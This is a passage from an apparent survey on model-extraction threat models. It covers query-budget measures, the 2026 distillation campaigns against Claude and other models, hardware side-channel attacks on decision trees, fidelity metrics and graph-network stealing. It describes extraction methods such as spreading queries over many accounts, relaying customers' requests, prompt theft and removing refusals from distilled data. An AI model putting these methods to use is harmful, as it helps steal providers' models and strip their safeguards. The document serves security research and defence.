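Both measures are meant to account for how hard the target is to copy, but they give odd results across domains. Solving for the $d + 1$ parameters of a logistic regression takes $d + 1$ queries, so $E_\theta$ is exactly 1. Sending 45,000 queries to a ResNet-34 with 21 million weights gives about 0.002. By this measure, the attack on the image network is over 400 times as efficient, even though its copy is imperfect and equation solving produces an exact one. The second measure, $E_D$, also gives odd results for small tables. It was 0.08 when Tasumi and colleagues sent 500 queries to a model trained on about 6,500 rows of Adult, but 21 when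 they sent 1,900 to a model trained on about 90 rows of Arrhythmia. An image attack with that ratio would have sent about a million queries, far more than most do.

For a commercial language model, an attacker usually can't calculate either measure. Developers tend to keep the number of parameters and the size of the training set secret. Even if they disclosed both, it would be unclear what counts as one training sample in a mixture of running text, conversations and feedback. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge that the score per parameter may be impossible to measure against a real API.

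| Unit | Best use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Attacks on the same kind of target with answers of equal size | Answers of varying length; tasks spread over many requests |
| Output tokens | Amount of text collected from a language model | Classifiers; services that divide text differently |
| Price | Theft compared with honest training | Flat subscriptions and stolen credentials; leaves out training costs |
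| Queries per parameter | Similar targets of known size | Undefined if the size is secret |
| Queries per training sample | Targets trained on one known dataset | Undefined if the data are secret or have no natural unit |

### The 2026 distillation campaigns

American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of the largest known attempts to copy language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three of these developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

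| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not stand out for a busy programmer. A per-account budget can therefore be far smaller than the attacker's total. Usage also varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Some accounts belonged to resellers, which mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

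The target can also change during an attack. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax therefore collected answers from at least two models, whereas an attacker in an image-classifier experiment uses the whole query budget on one fixed target.

The requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also show that a response's length is an imperfect measure of its value. Some were requests for Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its scores. A grade may be only one token long, but it can guide training on a much longer answer that the developer's own model wrote.

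By the summer the numbers were much larger. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, described a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, gives a fuller account and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), a French news article, puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

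Alibaba accounted for about three quarters of them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to the company between May and July. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If those accounts made all the exchanges, each averaged about 43,000, over 60 times the February figure.

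Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. These figures are too vague to compare with Anthropic's counts, but they cover tokens as well as requests, unlike the February figures.

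The agencies also described developers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. With a flat subscription, an extra query costs nothing until the account reaches its limit, so multiplying queries by the listed API price would overstate what the attacker paid. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen payment cards and access keys among the distillers' methods, and when attackers use these, the number of queries no longer determines what they pay.

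### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations. The Chinese government has repeatedly rejected such accusations. Its embassy in Washington called earlier American claims baseless, according to The Express Tribune. After US accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had done so. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

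When the joint advisory appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that her reply did not address the allegations against each company or the account of how they routed their requests.

The Commerce Ministry's second argument has some merit, since Anthropic itself describes distillation as a common and legitimate method. Fortune (2026) discussed where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. For a threat model, that depends on whether the owner consented, and Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. The exchange counts are harder to interpret because some requests may never have become training data. For example, the agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding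 tool for its own software development.

It is also unclear how much the campaigns contributed to the accused companies' models. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. An article in Just Security makes a still weaker claim, that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. None of these sources reports such a test, which only the accused companies could run.

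A count of exchanges can't replace that test. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies in Anthropic's February post, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each of its 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 150 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain large models, but they could still be valuable for fine-tuning a particular skill. The figure also covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI has told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees also harvested output from OpenAI's models.

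The agencies' case against DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek might have used those two for later versions of V3, but not in the period given, and not for the R1 that it released in January 2025. The agencies make a stronger point when they object that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data, though this would be true wherever the data came from.

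Both sides' claims call for caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. Its February post presents the campaigns as further evidence for those restrictions. The accused companies have an equally obvious interest in denying the accusations, and the Chinese government has rejected them in general terms without addressing the specific evidence. The existence of large campaigns is therefore better supported than any estimate of their effect.

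### Answers to other people's queries

According to ClawBeat's summary of a report by the security news site The Hacker News, some distillers also bought transcripts of users' conversations from third-party resellers. An attacker who buys transcripts sends no queries, so a threat model that measures capability by the number of queries sent would rate this attacker's capability as zero.

Transcripts have one advantage over the attacker's own queries as training material, because they pair the target's answers with prompts that real users wrote. If the reference for a language model's data is the prompts of its own users, bought transcripts count as original data, the highest level of knowledge. But the buyer has less control, since they can't aim questions at the substitute's weaknesses, as in active learning, or repeat a prompt to estimate probabilities. They may also struggle to verify which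 model wrote the answers.

ClawBeat describes two other methods that fall between buying and querying. Some companies fed Claude conversations between users and the companies' own models, and some silently passed their customers' requests on to it. In both cases the company still queries the target, but its customers write the prompts. The company gets realistic prompts at no extra cost, and the provider sees ordinary questions, which are harder to recognise as an attack than thousands of variations on one template.

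Grosse and colleagues had found a simpler version of this situation before the campaigns became known. Outsiders could see the model's outputs in 44.5% of the systems they sampled, but could both see outputs and send queries in only 35.3%. In about one system in ten, then, an attacker could see the outputs without choosing the inputs. For example, a property website might print its model's valuation beside every house. Anyone could copy each house's size, age, location and valuation, and train a substitute model on that data. Grosse and colleagues know of only one paper that comes close to studying such an attack, and they recommend more work on these attacks.

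### Decision trees on hardware the attacker controls

An attacker with access to the machine that runs a model can learn more from each query than the answer contains. The image threat model excludes such attacks. Two recent attacks on decision trees combine queries with this access, and they show how much a query count leaves out when it ignores the access.

In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) briefly drop a chip's voltage to make a decision tree take the wrong branch at a chosen test, then infer the test from the changed answer. In software trials on a tree with 147 leaves, this took 4,092 queries, compared with 11,460 for the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. On a tree with nine leaves, it took 164 queries instead of 169.

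On a real circuit board, the voltage drops often failed, and Wang and colleagues had to repeat them. Copying a small tree for diagnosing diabetes took about 1,900 queries on top of the 248 in the software trial. The total was over eight times the 256 queries that the ordinary query attack needed. They had also switched off the board's protection against such faults. They expect more precise equipment to reduce the extra queries. For now, the saving depends on hardware that the query count does not include.

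*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the operating system or virtual-machine software of a cloud server and can see from traces in the processor which branch each test took, even when the model runs in a protected area. The table compares TrEEStealer with the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on five of the ten trees tested. The target returned no confidence values.

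| Tree | Leaves | Tramèr and colleagues: queries | Fidelity | TrEEStealer: queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 158 | 28,088 | 100% | 4,090 | 100% |
| Parkinsons | 17 | 407 | 89% | 296 | 100% |
| Spam | 207 | 3,305 | 82% | 12,165 | 100% |
| Diabetes | 126 | 193 | 54% | 6,508 | 100% |
| CT Slices | 235 | 145 | 3% | 20,632 | 100% |

TrEEStealer copied all ten trees perfectly, but it used fewer queries than the older attack on only three of them. By query count alone, it would look like the weaker attack on the other seven. On CT Slices, the older attack used few queries because it failed. At higher precision, it generated so many queries that it exceeded the experiment's one-hour limit.

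The two papers also report very different query counts for the same older attack. On Appliances trees with the same number of columns, leaves and levels, Wang and colleagues needed 10,342 queries, while Sander and colleagues needed 28,088. The two groups chose the precision of the threshold search in different ways, which may explain the gap. Even for one attack on one kind of tree, the number of queries depends on the experimental settings as well as the method.

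### Describing access instead of counting queries

A query count still works for comparing attacks on similar classifiers when every attacker uses an ordinary account. In other settings, the capability entry in the threat model should describe how the attacker gets answers, including the query count.

| Source of answers | Who chooses the inputs | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The attacker | The service's rules, price and monitoring |
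| Many accounts | The attacker | How many accounts they can open, and how soon the provider links them |
| Customers' requests passed to the target | The attacker's customers | The number of customers, and the price of each request |
| Bought transcripts | Other users of the target | What is for sale, and whether it is genuine |
| Published outputs | The owner or the owner's users | How much the owner publishes |
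| Control of the hardware | The attacker | Physical or administrator access, as well as queries |

For language models, the entry should also give the number of output tokens collected. It should count only answers the attacker can use, because the US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. An attacker might then learn less from a million answers than from a smaller number of unaltered ones.

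The second column of the table determines which methods an attacker can use. Active learning, the threshold search in a decision tree and the logit-bias attack all require the attacker to choose each input after seeing the previous answer. A customer with a few thousand queries can do this, but someone who has only bought transcripts can't, even with ten million of them.

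## The attacker's goals and how success is measured

Whether a query budget is large or small depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinction between accuracy and fidelity that the image threat model uses. It also named two motives for copying a model. Theft for profit mainly requires accuracy, while reconnaissance for a later attack requires fidelity.

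### Functional equivalence, fidelity and accuracy

For most neural networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact weights from queries. Doubling the weights that lead into a typical hidden unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output the same, so no query can tell the two networks apart. The strictest realistic goal is therefore functional equivalence, in which $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. Fidelity asks for similar answers only on inputs from a chosen distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$:

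$$\text{Fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[S(\hat f(x), f(x))\big]$$

Here $S$ scores how similar two answers are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested only label agreement and left other choices of $S$ to future work. Task accuracy is the easiest of the three goals, because the copy doesn't have to repeat the target's mistakes.

Functional equivalence can be out of reach even for tiny networks. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with $3k$ hidden units take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy, where $p$ is the number of values an input can have. Such a network with 15 hidden units and 256-valued pixels as inputs would take about a trillion queries. These networks return zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to find the rare inputs where they don't. A language model that changed its behaviour only after a secret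 phrase would pose the same problem. A three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{15}$ possibilities.

Ordinary networks are easier to copy, and Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer by calculating their weights. As the attacker moves an input along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, when the rate jumps. Comparing the rates before and after the jump reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which a later step recovers. The method needs logits with about 16 significant digits, so it fails against a service that returns only labels or text.

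In one experiment on the accuracy goal, the attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels. The attacker queried the target with only 250 of them and used a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. The copy reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 86.51% for a copy trained only on the answers to 4,000 queries. Reporting only the 250 queries would leave out how much the other 49,750 pictures helped.

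Copies trained on the same answers can still differ. Jagielski and colleagues repeated an attack on a classifier of clothing pictures, using different random starting weights and a different order of training pictures. The resulting models agreed on 93.4% of test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of random-pixel images, so fidelity depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity in that experiment. It isn't a general limit, since a copy of a house-number classifier in the same paper reached 97.61%.

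Both the accuracy and the fidelity goal need new measures when the output isn't a class.

| Goal | Class | Number | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | Same label for every input | Same number for every input, within a stated tolerance | Same probability for every answer to every prompt |
| Task performance | Share of correct labels | Average error | Scores on a set of benchmarks |
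| Fidelity | Label agreement | R-squared between the two models' outputs | Agreement in meaning, relative to the target's agreement with itself |
| Transferability | Altered inputs that change both models' labels | Altered inputs that shift both models' numbers by a stated amount | Prompts that make both models fail in the same way |

The first column covers both image and tabular classifiers, but accuracy can mislead when one class is very common, as in the credit data Pereira and colleagues used.

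### Copies that predict numbers

Suppose a property website's model values four houses, and an attacker has trained a copy. All figures are in thousands.

| House | Sale price | Target's valuation | Copy's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 200 | 220 |
| B | 280 | 300 | 310 |
| C | 420 | 400 | 390 |
| D | 460 | 500 | 480 |

The two models never give the same number, so label agreement would be zero. R-squared is a better measure of fidelity. It compares the squared differences between the models with the spread of the target's own valuations around their average $\bar f$:

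$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2} = 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{50{,}000} = 0.98$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that values every house at the target's average valuation scores 0. Task performance is instead measured by comparing each model's predictions with the sale prices. The target is wrong by 30 on average and the copy by 25, so this copy is both faithful to the target and slightly more accurate.

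R-squared depends on which houses are in the test. If the target had valued the four houses at 340, 345, 355 and 360 and the copy had differed from it by the same amounts, R-squared would be −3. A study should therefore also report the average difference in the original units. Correlation is a poor substitute, because a copy that values every house 50,000 higher than the target does still correlates perfectly with it.

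### Copies that write text

Researchers test a language model on a set of benchmarks, such as exam questions, programming tasks and factual questions, each with its own scoring, so the model has no single accuracy. If a copy gains ten points in programming and loses ten in factual knowledge, its average stays the same, so the scores need to be reported separately.

Fidelity is harder to measure, because two answers can have the same meaning and no words in common. Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The target answers, "Air pressure is lower at high altitude." One copy answers, "The atmosphere pushes down less up there." Another answers, "Air pressure is higher at high altitude." F1, the measure of word overlap used for SQuAD, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The first copy agrees with the target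 but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. The second contradicts the target but shares six of its seven words, so it scores $12/14$, or 86%.

Short factual answers have the same problem. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country a Malaysian town divides in two. The dataset's answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so a test that requires the same words marks "Brunei" wrong. Yao, Liu and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge. Such a judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also be wrong, particularly about a confident answer on a specialised subject.

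Sampling adds another difficulty, because a language model that draws its tokens at random often disagrees with itself. Suppose a target recommends one of three books, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two separate answers from it name the same book with probability

$$\sum_a p_a^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

A perfect copy would therefore agree with the target only 46% of the time. An imperfect copy that always recommended the most likely book would agree 60% of the time, so simple agreement can rank it above a perfect one. Exact agreement also becomes very unlikely as answers get longer. If each token has a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 100-token answer matches completely only 0.6% of the time.

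If the service allows it, the tester can remove most of the randomness by having both models always choose the most likely token. Otherwise, the tester can repeat each prompt, group the answers by meaning and compare how often each group appears. With enough repeats, the perfect copy of the book recommender scores best on this comparison, but the test takes many more queries.

A correction that takes less work is to compare the copy's score with the target's score against itself. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) did this for copies of ChatGPT. The word overlap with one of ChatGPT's answers was 19.5 for the base model without imitation training, 42.5 for the copy with the most imitation data, and 49.2 for a second answer from ChatGPT. If the base model's score is set to 0% and ChatGPT's second answer to 100%, the copy reached 77%.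 This percentage is much more informative than the raw 42.5, although it still measures wording and not meaning.

### Fooling the target with its own copy

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether stolen copies of text classifiers help an attacker fool the originals. The targets were BERT models for two sentiment tasks (TP-US and Yelp reviews) and two topic tasks (AG news and blog posts). The attacker queried them with other reviews or news articles and trained a copy on the returned probabilities. For the cheapest target, this took 7,098 queries and cost an estimated $7.10.

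The attacker then examined the copy's internals to find the words that most influenced its prediction, and introduced plausible typos into them, such as "agg" for "egg". These are the results when the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Altered texts that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US reviews | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% |
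| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% |
| AG news | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Blog posts | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% |

Three other ways of altering the text, which did not use the copy's gradients, fooled the targets less often on every task. But the comparison doesn't include typos chosen with an ordinary BERT classifier trained without querying the target, so it doesn't show how much stealing the model helped. The blog classifier's copy was by far the least accurate relative to its target, yet attacks made with it transferred most often, so a copy's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

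Knowing the target's architecture also matters more for this goal than for accuracy. On AG News, He and colleagues tried each combination of a larger and a smaller BERT.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

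The accuracies differ by at most 1.1 points, while transferability varies by 22 points. Oliynyk and colleagues cite image experiments by Juuti and colleagues in which using the target's architecture also raised transferability. Access to probabilities also mattered more for transferability than for accuracy. When the BERT targets returned only labels, the copies lost 0.4 to 2.6 points of accuracy but 8 to 15 points of transferability. The value of each kind of knowledge therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and a ranking based on accuracy can't be assumed to hold for other goals.

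A "small" alteration also needs a new definition. For images, researchers usually limit how far any pixel may change, and a low enough limit keeps a picture of a grebe recognisable. In text, the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the correct label, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. A study should therefore limit the number of edits and also have people check that the correct label hasn't changed.

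Tables have columns that can't move freely. Tasumi and colleagues mention body weight and blood pressure as typical medical features. If a table also contains height and body mass index, a patient who is 1.80 metres tall and goes from 80 to 81 kilograms must also go from an index of 24.7 to 25.0. A row that changes only the weight contradicts itself, and a service could reject it. Other columns, such as place of birth, can't change at all. One way to include these limits is

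$$\max_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{s_j} \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{V}$$

where $s_j$ is a typical spread for numeric column $j$ and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of rows that could describe a real person. Categorical columns need separate rules.

Even a small, valid change to the input may rightly alter the prediction. A lender that requires an income of 40,000 should treat 39,900 and 40,100 differently. For tables, an adversarial example should therefore be a change that affects the model's decision without affecting the actual outcome being predicted. For example, an applicant might get a loan approved by misstating a detail, without becoming any more likely to repay.

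### Style, reasoning and facts

In early 2023, many developers believed they could nearly match ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on ChatGPT's answers. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Most of the broad training data came from conversations that users had already posted online, so the researchers didn't need to query ChatGPT for them.

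Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of exam questions, programming and factual questions, the copies did no better than the base models they were built on. Using larger base models improved the results, while adding more imitation data didn't. The copies had learned ChatGPT's layout and confident tone. When asked to compare two reinforcement-learning methods, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so replacing human judges with a language model didn't solve the problem.

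Copies of reasoning models have since shown much larger gains in problem solving. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students built on Qwen2.5, an open model family, on about 800,000 samples. It reported that its distilled models outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that training on step-by-step traces transfers much of a teacher's reasoning ability and works substantially better than training on final answers. When the traces are hidden, a separate model can write plausible steps from the question, the answer and any summary, and the paper reports that training on these invented steps also substantially improves a student's reasoning.

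Factual knowledge has not transferred as well. Yao and colleagues tested four of DeepSeek's student models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after distillation.

| Starting model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
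| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |

The average of the two scores fell for all four students, by between 1.7 and 9.6 points. R1 scored 28.5% and 79.0%, more than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 on both tests, so the teacher's improvement did not carry over to the students. In longer answers, some of the students' errors may also come from the teacher. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, made more false statements than their non-reasoning counterparts on all six of its tests.

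He, Yen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They continued training a small language model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. One version learned to predict the next token of real text, while others also learned to match the probabilities of a larger teacher model. Matching the teacher improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. When the small model started from random weights instead, a moderate amount of matching improved both.

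The teacher was more confident about tokens in mathematics and instructions than in ordinary text. By the end of its earlier training, the student had learned 67% of the test facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least confident, so most of the facts it had left to learn were ones on which the teacher had low confidence. For the hardest of these, mixing in the teacher's probabilities roughly halved the training signal towards the correct token. Using the teacher only where it was confident kept most of the gain in reasoning and lowered factual recall by about one percentage point.

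This distillation was done with permission and full access to the teacher's probabilities. A thief who receives only text could do worse. If the teacher names the right year 30% of the time, about 70% of its sampled answers would teach the student a wrong year. Reasoning may transfer better because the same steps apply to many problems, whereas a student can learn an obscure fact only from an answer that contains it. Gudibande and colleagues' findings still largely hold for facts, but no longer for reasoning and programming.

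### Copying only part of a model

In an experiment by Okada and colleagues, cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, an attacker scored higher by copying only some of an image classifier's classes. Copying only some classes changes the rest of the threat model, because only some of the original data are relevant and the substitute needs a different output layer. A partial goal also needs its own test, because choosing among two classes is easier than choosing among ten, and a higher score may partly reflect the easier task. Testing the full copy on the same two classes would separate this effect from better copying. In Jagielski and colleagues' definition of fidelity, a partial goal is a narrower choice of $\mathcal{D}_F$.

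Gudibande and colleagues compared broad copying of a language model with copying one of its skills. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Base model | No imitation data | General conversations | Similar questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

About 6,000 generated question-and-answer pairs closed 64% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, while a far larger set of conversations made the model worse. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match. A model trained on conversations tends to answer at length, while one trained on short answers learns the expected format. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the 6,000 pairs taught the model many new facts.

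Attackers who target a general-purpose model usually aim to copy only some of its capabilities. With enough queries, an attacker can cover most of what a bird classifier does, but no realistic number of queries covers everything a language model does, which includes writing code, translating, giving medical information and refusing some requests. Most attackers also start with a capable model of their own and need help only where it is weak. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to "help train, reproduce, or improve another model", which includes this kind of partial copying. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies tried to distil the best capabilities of each American model in the 2026 campaigns. A student model that learns from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok can't be faithful to all of them, because they give different answers.

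Fidelity to the whole target is a poor measure of success for such an attacker. Improvement on the chosen skill is better. If $A$ is a benchmark score, the share of the gap that the attacker has closed is

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

This calculation gives the 64% for LLaMA 13B. The percentage can exceed 100% if the copy outperforms the target, and it is not meaningful if the attacker's model was already as good as the target. It also doesn't account for any loss in other skills, which the attacker must measure separately.

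Which skill an attacker copies may also affect whether the copy keeps the target's safeguards. Anthropic warned in February that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep them. Gudibande and colleagues, who used data from broad conversations, had found that their copies became less toxic with more imitation data because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. An attacker who collects only programming answers would gather few refusals for the copy to learn from, and one who wants an unrestricted model can remove refusals from the data.

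Some attackers want something other than the model's abilities. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the copying of behaviour into general and targeted extraction, and also covers the recovery of weights or architecture, the extraction of training data and the theft of prompts. The line between general and targeted extraction isn't always clear. A classifier with one task has little to copy beyond that task, and the survey cites Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT classifiers under both headings.

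Training data extraction is measured instead by the number of genuine records recovered, and it doesn't give the attacker a working model. Prompt theft can come closer to copying a service. A company may build a product by giving a public language model a long set of private instructions. An attacker who reconstructs those instructions can run them on the same model without training a substitute. Zhao and colleagues define success by how similar the stolen prompt is to the original, and also require the two prompts to produce similar answers. For an attacker who only wants the service, the answers matter more, because a differently worded prompt that produces the same behaviour is just as useful.

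## Graphs, control policies and motion prediction

An image classifier labels each picture on its own and accepts any arrangement of pixels. By contrast, a fraud detector may judge an account partly by the other accounts it trades with. Each action a robot's controller takes changes its next input. A model that forecasts where a car will go receives the tracks of real cars, which can't jump sideways or stop instantly.

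### How a graph network uses links

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a common design, each layer first averages the features of node $v$ and its neighbours $N(v)$, then applies learned weights to the result:

$$h_v = \frac{1}{1 + |N(v)|}\Big(x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big)$$

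A second layer repeats this with the new values, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours.

Suppose each paper has two features, recording whether it contains the words "neuron" and "theorem". A paper with features $(1, 0)$ cites two papers with features $(0, 1)$. The average over the three papers is $(1/3, 2/3)$, so a network that picks the subject with the larger value predicts "mathematics". Without the citations, it would predict "biology". An attacker who sees only the paper's words and the prediction would wrongly learn that "neuron" indicates mathematics. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls this dependence on connections a distinct difference from other networks, and notes that knowing the links makes extraction easier.

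### Seven kinds of attacker

*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers by which of three things they have: the features of some nodes in the target's graph, the links, and a "shadow graph". A shadow graph is a separate graph from the same domain, with features, links and some correct labels. There are seven types of attacker, excluding the one who has none of the three. The table shows the fidelity each type achieved on three citation networks.

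| Attack | Features | Links | Shadow graph | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | No | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

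The target models in Attacks 0 to 2 were trained on the whole graph and those in Attacks 3 to 6 on part of it, so scores can be compared only within each group.

In Attack 0, the attacker holds about a quarter of the nodes and knows the links around them, but not the features of the neighbours. Filling in the missing features with averages from nearby known nodes raised fidelity by 1 to 3 points. In Attack 1, the attacker has to invent the links, and does so by searching for ones that help classify the nodes. Fidelity was 10 to 24 points higher than with a network that ignored links.

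The attacker in Attack 2 knows every link but no features, and gives each node a unique identifier instead. On Citeseer and Pubmed, this worked worse than using features and ignoring links. The copy also cannot classify a paper added to the network later, because that paper had no identifier during training.

In Attack 3, the attacker trains a model on the shadow graph's own labels. As Shen, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, this attack never queries the target, so it isn't model stealing in the usual sense. Its fidelity is still close to the target's accuracy, which was 81.6% on Cora, 69.7% on Citeseer and 80.6% on Pubmed. Most image experiments lack this baseline. Attacks 4 and 5, which used the target's answers on about a tenth of the nodes, gained at most 2.2 points over Attack 3, so an attacker with a good labelled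 graph had little reason to query the target.

### When the attacker supplies the links

Wu and colleagues attacked transductive models, which learn from one fixed graph and classify the remaining nodes of that graph. To query such a model, an attacker needs nodes inside the owner's graph, which they might get by, for example, opening accounts in a payment network. Shen and colleagues considered this unrealistic and attacked inductive models, which can also classify nodes in graphs they have never seen. Here the attacker submits their own graph, and each query consists of a node and its surroundings.

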